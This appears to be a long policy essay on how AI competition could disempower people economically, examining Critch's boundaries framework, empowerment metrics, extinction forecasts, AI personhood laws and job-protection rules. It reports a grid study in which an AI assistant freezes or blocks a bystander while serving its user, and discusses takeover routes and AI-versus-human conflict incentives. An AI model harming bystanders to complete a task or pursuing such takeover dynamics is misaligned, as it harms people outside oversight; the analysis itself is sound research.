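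*Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) points out that the intuition behind Markov blankets comes from networks without time or feedback loops. People's lives are full of these loops, because what they do changes what they perceive next. Critch's version does at least follow events from one moment to the next.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of someone's model. Work inspired by the neuroscientist Karl Friston often treats it as a real border in the world, and the paper argues that the mathematics alone can't justify this. Beck and Ramstead likewise say that a Markov blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system in two.

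The infiltration score also depends on which possible histories we include. If we included only histories in which nothing ever happens, almost any dividing line would score zero, because there would be nothing outside to learn about. Someone would have to decide which burglaries, storms and diseases are realistic enough to include.

Researchers may solve some of these problems and learn to locate a person's boundary much more precisely. Even then, the measure would not change when that person loses a customer.

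### Why a cheaper offer is not a violation

The AI firm's offer affects the tax preparer through a chain of small steps.

| Step | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI firm offers a client a $30 tax return | Environment |
| 2 | The client accepts | Environment |
| 3 | The preparer reads the client's goodbye email | Passive boundary |
| 4 | She worries and decides to cut her price | Interior |
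| 5 | She writes to her remaining clients | Active boundary |

The firm affects her thoughts and actions only through what she perceives. Her perceptions, Pₜ, come after the vertical bar in the formula, which means the formula takes them as known and leaves out any influence that comes through them. She can therefore lose $27,000 a year with an infiltration score of zero, and the score would also be zero if she gained that much.

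For the same reason, the formula misses most lies and threats, which also arrive through people's eyes and ears. On its own, it is therefore weaker than the ban on fraud and threats that defines rule-abiding AI. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) partly fills this gap. It says an AI must not interfere with people's perceptions or thoughts in ways that reduce their ability to decide for themselves whether to correct it. But a completely honest, cheaper offer would pass this test too.

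Critch's example of an electrician shows how narrow this protection is. An electrician may not sneak into your home and unplug the heater, even if that would prevent electrical problems. But if AI firms bid up the price of electricity until you unplug the heater yourself, your home is just as cold even though nobody has crossed its boundary.

The loss could show up in one other part of Critch's definition, which says that a living system survives only if its environment stays "sufficiently hospitable". Critch describes this as having a niche and connects it with jobs. A preparer without clients has lost her niche as a preparer. But this is a condition for survival, and Critch does not say that anyone has to provide a hospitable environment. The condition may also not fail until very late, since someone who moves in with relatives and skips meals is still making decisions that keep her alive.

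### A safe place to walk away to

Critch also uses boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution treats each side's disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal) as fixed, but the negotiation itself can change it. For example, if someone threatens you during a business meeting, you may have them arrested instead of just going home. Nash wrote about this problem in 1953.

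Boundaries can stabilize the disagreement point by giving each person a safe place to walk away to. If the talks fail, Critch says, you can "go home and do your own thing". Where no wall or custom protects such a place, Critch suggests asking whether the parties would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries.

The value of a safe home in a negotiation depends on what its owner can do at home. Suppose a farmer grows most of what she needs on her own land, while the tax preparer lives entirely on her fees. Both start with the equivalent of $30,000 a year, and competition from AI then cuts what each earns by trading by 90%.

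| | Farmer | Tax preparer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what she produces for herself | $20,000 | $0 |
| Income from trade before AI | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Income from trade after AI | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total after AI | $21,000 | $3,000 |

If an AI firm then offers each of them a job, the farmer can turn it down and live on $21,000. The preparer's home is just as safe, but she would have only $3,000 if she refused. Protecting her home stops the firm from making her position worse during the talks, but competition had already made it worse before they began. Most people today are more like the preparer. Even the farmer would be in trouble if she rented her land and AI firms could outbid her for it.

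### Drawing a larger boundary

One possible fix is to draw boundaries around larger systems, as Critch already does for social groups and countries. For the tax-preparing profession, the interior would be its members, with their training and shared methods, and the boundary would be their dealings with clients.

This does not change the infiltration score, because both orders and the news that they have stopped arrive through the profession's passive boundary. But it lets us see whether the profession can sustain itself. If nobody trains as a tax preparer any more, the profession has died as a living system, even if every former preparer is alive and well.

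If we treated that death as a violation, we would have to condemn a lot of ordinary competition. Hand-loom weavers also had a profession, and protecting it would have meant stopping people from buying cheaper cloth. Every new technology that makes an old skill useless would count as a violation.

A boundary around the whole human economy, meaning people and human-run firms trading with one another, would be more selective. That economy survived the collapse of hand-loom weaving because employers eventually needed people for other work. It would end only if AI took over nearly everything that people do for each other. A theory using this boundary could therefore detect AI outcompeting people in general without classing ordinary competition between people as a harm.

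Consent is harder to judge at the scale of an economy. A paramecium decides whether to open its membrane, but the human economy has no single decision process. Each customer who buys from an AI firm opens the boundary slightly, and no customer decides how far it should open in total. We would also have to decide whether an AI-run firm with human shareholders is inside or outside the boundary.

Nothing in the mathematics justifies protecting the human economy but not the weavers. Someone has to make that choice on moral grounds, so the larger boundary would lose some of the objectivity that led Critch to favor boundaries over preferences.

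### Protecting food, energy and land

A second repair would protect what people need to stay alive. Critch suggests that an AI has often done enough work when it has provided enough to sustain a living system, such as food for a person or money for a business. It has done too much if it violates a boundary, for example by moving a company's money without permission. Critch's suggestion is about when an AI should stop working, but we could extend it to a rule that AI must leave people enough food, energy and land to live on.

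Such a rule would catch some of the outbidding that earlier measures miss. Suppose the earlier household, which has $1,500 a year to spend on electricity, needs at least 4,000 kilowatt-hours for heating, cooking and refrigeration.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity it can afford | Does it have enough? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 10,000 kilowatt-hours | Yes |
| $0.30 | 5,000 | Yes |
| $0.50 | 3,000 | No |

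AI firms could double the price without breaking the rule, but they could not raise it to $0.50 unless someone helped the household pay. The rule would also have applied in Bengal, where people starved although nobody had entered their homes or taken their food.

Whether the rule condemns ordinary competition depends on whom it protects. If it covered businesses, any rival that won enough of a bakery's customers would break it, because a bakery needs customers to survive. If it covered only people, competitors could take all of the tax preparer's clients without breaking it, as long as she could still get food, heating and somewhere to live.

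It would be hard to say who had broken the rule. If 100 AI firms each pushed up the price of electricity by about a third of a cent, together they could raise it from $0.15 to $0.50, though no single firm's increase would leave anyone cold. The rule also doesn't cover political power. Like animals in a good zoo, people could have plenty of food and warm homes and still have no say in how others run their society.

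### Measuring what people can still bring about

A third repair would be to measure people's power directly, so that a loss is detected whatever its cause. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines one such measure, empowerment, as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states. If someone can reliably bring about any of eight different futures, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If competition leaves her with only two, without anyone touching her, it falls to 1 bit.

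In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a version of this measure to study people an AI affects but does not serve. In their simulations, an AI assistant helped a user on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, while a bystander tried to reach goals on the same grid. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later and compared the result with a reference case in which the assistant acted at random.

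They tested 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained the assistant in two ways. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
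| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had told the assistant to hinder the bystander. The researchers suspect that the goal-serving assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

Freezing someone looks like a boundary violation, but much of the other behaviour does not. In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or used boxes to narrow the way through. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. An AI firm that buys the last affordable building in town, or has no reason to hire anyone, could reduce people's options in similar ways. Measuring empowerment therefore detects losses that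 measuring infiltration misses, at least in a very simple world.

It also counts a lot of ordinary competition as wrong if we apply it to one person at a time. The tax preparer would lose just as much empowerment if a talented human rival took her clients, and a job applicant loses some when a better-qualified applicant is hired.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures what someone could have achieved without an AI adviser, minus what she can expect to achieve with one, judged by the goals she started with. This index can detect harm from bad advice, even though advice reaches people through their perceptions. A version for markets would compare the preparer's income with and without the AI firm, using Mohseni's no-interaction baseline, and show a loss of $27,000. But this comparison raises the same problem as the previous one, because it would show the same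 loss if the competitor were human.

We could allow ordinary competition by adding up everyone's empowerment. If 90 clients each gain 0.1 bits from having more money to spend and the preparer loses two bits, the total rises by seven bits. But adding up empowerment would also allow a few people to be ruined whenever enough others gained a little.

Yang and colleagues tried something similar by training an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only to empower the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the researchers had no objective way to decide how much weight to give each person.

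*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that AI should increase a long-term total of human power, meaning people's ability to pursue many different goals, with a penalty for inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) explains how the total can also account for people's limited rationality and for social norms. A strong enough penalty for inequality would reverse the verdict on the preparer, but it might also have blocked the power loom.

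Heitzig and Potham also want AI to manage the balance of power between people and AI. Tracking this balance may be the best way to separate the general case from ordinary competition, which moves power from one person to another, whereas AI systems that own themselves and take nearly everyone's clients move power from people to AI. If a few people own the AI, however, the balance may seem acceptable even though most people have lost their influence, so the proposal would still have to rely heavily on its penalty for inequality.

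Power is also hard to measure when it depends on someone else's goodwill. A person who receives $30,000 a year from the owner of an AI company may have many options today, and a measure that covers only the next three steps, as in the grid experiment, would give her a high score. A long-term measure would require a good estimate of the chance that the payments will stop.

### Critch's forecast of industrial dehumanization

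Critch's 2024 essay predicts "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate a group of industries that can together sustain an economy without people. These economic changes end with people dying, but they need not violate anyone's boundary. The table adds dates to Critch's estimates for this route and for an early loss of control over AI.

| Route to extinction | Total chance | Most likely time for it to become unavoidable | When the last people would die |
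|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 percentage points) | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

Critch expects industrial dehumanization partly because some people would accept AI as humanity's successor and use obedient AI to bring that about. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. These conversations are weak evidence for the percentage, and much weaker evidence for a 50% chance of extinction.

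Companies could take many of the economic steps without crossing anyone's boundary. For example, they could replace their staff, switch to automated suppliers or buy farmland from willing sellers. Critch expects people to die later from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a mixture of these. Weapons and poisonous gas clearly cross the boundary of the body. Depletion crosses a boundary if a company drains water from under someone else's land. If the company only uses up water it owns, the rule protecting food, energy and land would detect the harm, but checking for infiltration would not.

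An alarm based on infiltration might therefore stay silent through the 2030s and go off only when people had little power left to respond. A measure of total human power could give an earlier warning, since it would start to fall as people lost their jobs, their customers and their influence over companies.

Critch instead proposes an economic remedy, in which countries cooperate permanently to sustain industries that serve people and not machines, including healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would have a commercial reason to support policies that keep people alive and well. Critch compares this to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulators, except that humanity would be the special interest group. Critch favours healthcare in particular and has co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients research health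 questions and prepare for appointments.

One reader of the essay asked how people could keep this kind of political influence without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that they must keep some power over the economy, for example as the patients healthcare serves. Another reader worried that industries run by AI would buy up all the resources before hospitals and farms could get them. Both problems depend on income, because a hospital company has a commercial reason to keep people alive only as long as they or someone else can pay.

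## Which laws could keep a place for people in the market?

Laws could keep people in the market by stopping AI from owning firms, reserving some work for people, or helping people negotiate better terms. Taxes and public funds can replace lost wages, but they don't give anyone customers or a job. Most rules that do give people customers or jobs also raise prices, and they have gaps that an AI firm could use without breaking the law.

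### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems currently aren't. If a state keeps it that way, an AI-run firm's profits must belong to people or companies, at least on paper. This protection adds almost nothing to the prices buyers pay, because AI can still do the work.

Four US states had enacted laws against AI personhood by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

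| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the purposes of state law |
| Utah | 2024 | Public bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in state law |

Only Idaho and Utah clearly forbid AI personhood. North Dakota's bill began as a ban covering corporations as well as AI, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Tennessee's law is also a definition. It passed the state's House 93 to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

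Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists no final vote in the Senate. An Ohio bill would deny AI personhood and declare it nonsentient, but *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline.

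The enacted laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person. This could matter because Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks lawyers could argue for AI personhood by analogy with corporate rights. But the laws don't stop AI from running a company. The sponsors of Tennessee's law complained about AI chief executives, but the state's definition of "person" still includes corporations and doesn't prevent them from letting AI make their decisions.

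An AI-run firm can therefore avoid these laws by finding a human owner. Suppose the AI firm that took the tax preparer's clients pays someone $5,000 a year to own it on paper and sign forms. If it has 10,000 clients, this costs $0.50 per client, so it can still charge about $30.

The owner may not need any power. Bayern (2019), a law professor, describes limited liability companies (LLCs) that have no members at all, or thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. He argues that if one state allows such a company, the company can probably operate in the others too, because courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

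Companies already sell services that make this easier. The financial technology company Meow announced in May 2026 that a customer's AI agent could form an LLC and open its bank account in a single conversation, though a person still starts that conversation (Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state told the state's AI commission that AI probably couldn't be used to start an LLC there, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

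A stronger law would require that human owners receive the profits and can dismiss the AI at any time. Regulators would then have to find out who really owned and controlled each company. This became harder in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies from having to report their true owners.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to give AI some of the rights that these states deny it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that an AI that can't own property or enforce a contract has little to lose by fighting people, and that people who expect a fight have a reason to strike first. The table illustrates the problem with made-up numbers for what each side gets.

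| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

People and AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of the 3 they would each get from peace. This changes if AI can own property and sign contracts, and trade earns each side an extra 1 a year for as long as peace lasts. If a gain next year is worth 90% as much as the same gain now, trade is worth 10 in total to each side. If the other side stays peaceful, keeping the peace then brings 13 and attacking brings 5. Each side still has to trust the other not to attack first.

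The argument weakens as AI stops needing people. If trade with people earned an AI only 0.1 a year, peace would be worth 4 to it and attacking would be worth 5. If an AI already obeys the law, these rights do little to make people safer, but they let the AI accumulate its own property.

### The A-corp proposal

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a form of company they call the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. AI would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. AI can't run an ordinary Delaware corporation in this way, because the directors must be human.

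A-corps are mainly meant to help courts work out which AI did what, since AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The AI manager could give other systems narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank could check these permissions against a public registry almost instantly.

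Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because a bad choice could leave the A-corp without the money and compute it needs. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and close. The survivors would have consistent goals and something to lose, so fines and lawsuits would influence them as they do other companies.

But survivors that are good at keeping resources could also be good at outcompeting people. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Such taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among people, since AIs may have no use for leisure. People could also vote to ban AI from critical industries, or to let A-corps grow only if they had a record of trustworthy behaviour.

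These replies are reasonable while voters control their governments, but people could lose some of that control as their economic weight shrinks. Human ownership could also become less valuable. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might pay successful AI managers a salary of resources to spend on their own goals. If these salaries took a steady part of the gains, people's share of the economy would gradually shrink, as in Millidge's argument.

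### Plans in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware may test a similar kind of company. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. One person or company would own it and would have to give it enough capital. The AI-run company would keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend it, and the program would end after 30 months.

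Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous networks. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay's company leads the partnership behind it and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. The news site Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

Argentina's government sent its congress a more radical bill in May 2026 that would let an AI-run company have no human shareholders. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative for some acts, and a human founder with unlimited liability for its debts at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied. President Javier Milei says a defined legal category would make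 AI-run businesses easier to regulate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that it would leave nobody clearly accountable.

Laws that require each AI-run company to have one human representative and one human compliance officer would create very few jobs. If each person could serve 100 companies, 10,000 companies would employ only 200 people.

### Work that only people may do

Governments can protect more jobs by reserving the work itself for people. Illinois did this for therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling but may not let it treat clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

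Tennessee has had a weaker rule since July 2026. According to the legal blog network LexBlog, developers and operators may not advertise AI as able to act as a qualified mental health professional, and private individuals can sue those who do. A chatbot that isn't advertised this way can still discuss a user's depression.

The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, got a message saying that the state's law had banned it. They could still ask a general chatbot for similar help. It is too early to tell whether either law has given therapists more work. People who can't afford a therapist may lose a cheap source of help.

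Workers can also reserve jobs for people through a collective agreement. In 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bans fully automated port equipment and raises basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour. They had closed the ports for three days in October 2024, and employers could not move the cargo without them. Shipping companies can pass the cost on to their customers, but some may send more cargo through West Coast ports, where a few terminals are already automated.

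Laws could also let AI do the work but require a person to approve it. Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision.

A person can sign off on a decision without thinking about it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of how its system worked.

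How much work a sign-off rule protects depends on how long each check takes. Suppose a law required a person to approve each of the AI firm's $30 tax returns, and that person's time cost $20 an hour.

| Human involvement | Price of a return | Human work per 100 returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | None |
| Ten-second signature | $30.06 | 17 minutes |
| Ten-minute check | $33.33 | 17 hours |
| A person prepares the whole return | At least $60 | 300 hours |

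A ten-minute check might catch some expensive mistakes for an extra $3.33, but it would preserve less than 6% of the original work. Preserving all of it would at least double the price. Lawmakers could make checks more serious by holding the person who signs liable for mistakes, although that person would then charge more. If AI could do most of the work in industries such as healthcare and education, Critch's proposal to sustain them would require the same choice between low prices and preserving people's work.

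### Rules for fairer negotiations

Rules about negotiation aim to improve people's terms without taking work away from AI. The simplest rule requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Utah passed such a law for some consumer dealings in 2024, according to MultiState's *AI policy overview Utah*. Disclosure puts very little burden on buyers and may make them bargain harder, as people did in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues. But labels made no clear difference to what buyers would pay for AI-designed games, so disclosure may help people who haggle more than it helps human firms that compete with AI. A company might also avoid the rule by having an employee read out an AI's suggestions over the phone.

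Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to notify customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. Customers who see the notice can shop elsewhere, but the seller can still charge each of them a different price. A ban on individual prices would be stronger, but it would hurt some customers. In the earlier repair example, it would save one customer $30 but leave another without a repair. Sellers could also try to get around a ban by disguising individual prices as coupons or loyalty rewards.

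People could negotiate better with a capable AI agent of their own. A government could pay for agents for those who can't afford them, much as it pays for public defenders. This would help most when the other side had a better model, since people in Anthropic's experiment hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them worse prices. But an agent is little help if companies can refuse to deal with it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. A law could require large sellers to accept customers' agents, provided the agents identified themselves and met security standards. Sellers would have to spend money on security and would probably pass some of that cost on to customers.

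### Joint bargaining and competition law

Even an excellent agent can't help much if its owner has no good alternative to a deal. Joint bargaining can help then, because it stops people from undercutting each other the way the two towns in the earlier example did when they competed to repair an AI firm's machines.

But two repair companies that agreed on what to charge would usually break competition law, which treats this as price-fixing. American law exempts employees' unions, but generally not self-employed people. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients for $20 to $30 an hour refused new cases until the city raised their pay, which it did within weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, even though many people thought the lawyers deserved more.

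States can make exceptions. A California law from October 2025 lets ride-hailing drivers form unions and bargain together even though they are independent contractors. The law may raise fares, and it gives companies another reason to use driverless taxis, which already operate in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If those taxis become cheap enough, the companies will no longer need the drivers, even if the drivers bargain together.

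The tax preparer would gain even less from a union, because joint bargaining works for people who sell something the other side can't easily get elsewhere. If she and every other preparer agreed to charge $300, their clients could still go to the AI firm for $30.

A wider exemption would also need limits. If it covered all small suppliers, one AI system could run thousands of tiny companies that fixed their prices together. An exemption limited to people who sell their own labour would avoid this, although it wouldn't cover a family business that sells goods.

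### What if other countries don't follow?

Laws that protect human work raise costs, so a country that has them may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose such laws add $10 to the cost of a $100 chair. A foreign factory not bound by them can undercut the local one by $10. The country could add a $10 charge to imported chairs, which would protect the local factory's home market but leave its exports $10 more expensive abroad.

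The European Union's carbon charge on imports is a model for charging for the AI work used to make imported goods. Since January 2026, the charge has applied to goods such as steel and cement, so that foreign producers don't gain from weaker climate rules. Charging for AI work would be harder, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a chair whether a person or an AI did the factory's accounts, and many AI services don't pass through customs. A government would have to trace payments or require reports from foreign sellers, and other countries might respond with tariffs.

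Rules based on where the customer lives are harder to get around than rules based on where a company is registered. An AI therapy firm can't escape the Illinois law by moving to Argentina if it still serves people in Illinois, although Illinois may struggle to collect a fine. By contrast, a state's ban on legal personhood for AI does little if its courts have to recognize AI-run companies formed in another state.

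American states also face opposition from the federal government. An executive order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (PPC Land, *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*). Six months later, Illinois and other states had increased their regulation of AI, according to Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

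Arbel and colleagues think large economies could start alone and later recognise each other's A-corps, as countries already do with ordinary companies. They also propose that businesses must check the credentials of any AI they deal with or share liability for the harm it causes. A foreign AI firm that wanted an American bank account or American customers would then have a reason to register. This rule would have private companies do part of the enforcement, but it fails when both sides of a deal prefer to stay anonymous.

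### Who would enforce the rules later?

Rule-abiding AI would obey these laws, but AI-run firms could use their growing profits to lobby for repeal, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The workers who benefited from the laws would have less money to oppose repeal.

Protection like the dockworkers' can be temporary. Their contract expires in 2030, and the union will then need to win the ban on full automation again. If employers can run the ports without union members by then, a strike will no longer be much of a threat.

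This is a reason to make rules while people still have leverage, and to make them hard to repeal. Critics of the personhood bans object to that permanence. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) argues that these laws close the question permanently while research on AI is still under way. AI Frontiers also warns that legislators could lock in a decision they later regret, such as denying rights to an AI that turns out to be conscious.

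The objection is stronger for a ban on all AI rights than for a narrower rule that keeps firms under human ownership or reserves certain jobs. A legislature could also protect a narrow rule without making it permanent, for example by requiring a review every five years and keeping the rule unless three-fifths of legislators voted to end it. AI-run firms would then have to win over a large majority, but voters could still correct a mistake. The protection would have to be in a constitution, because a simple majority can usually repeal an ordinary law, including one that demands a larger majority.
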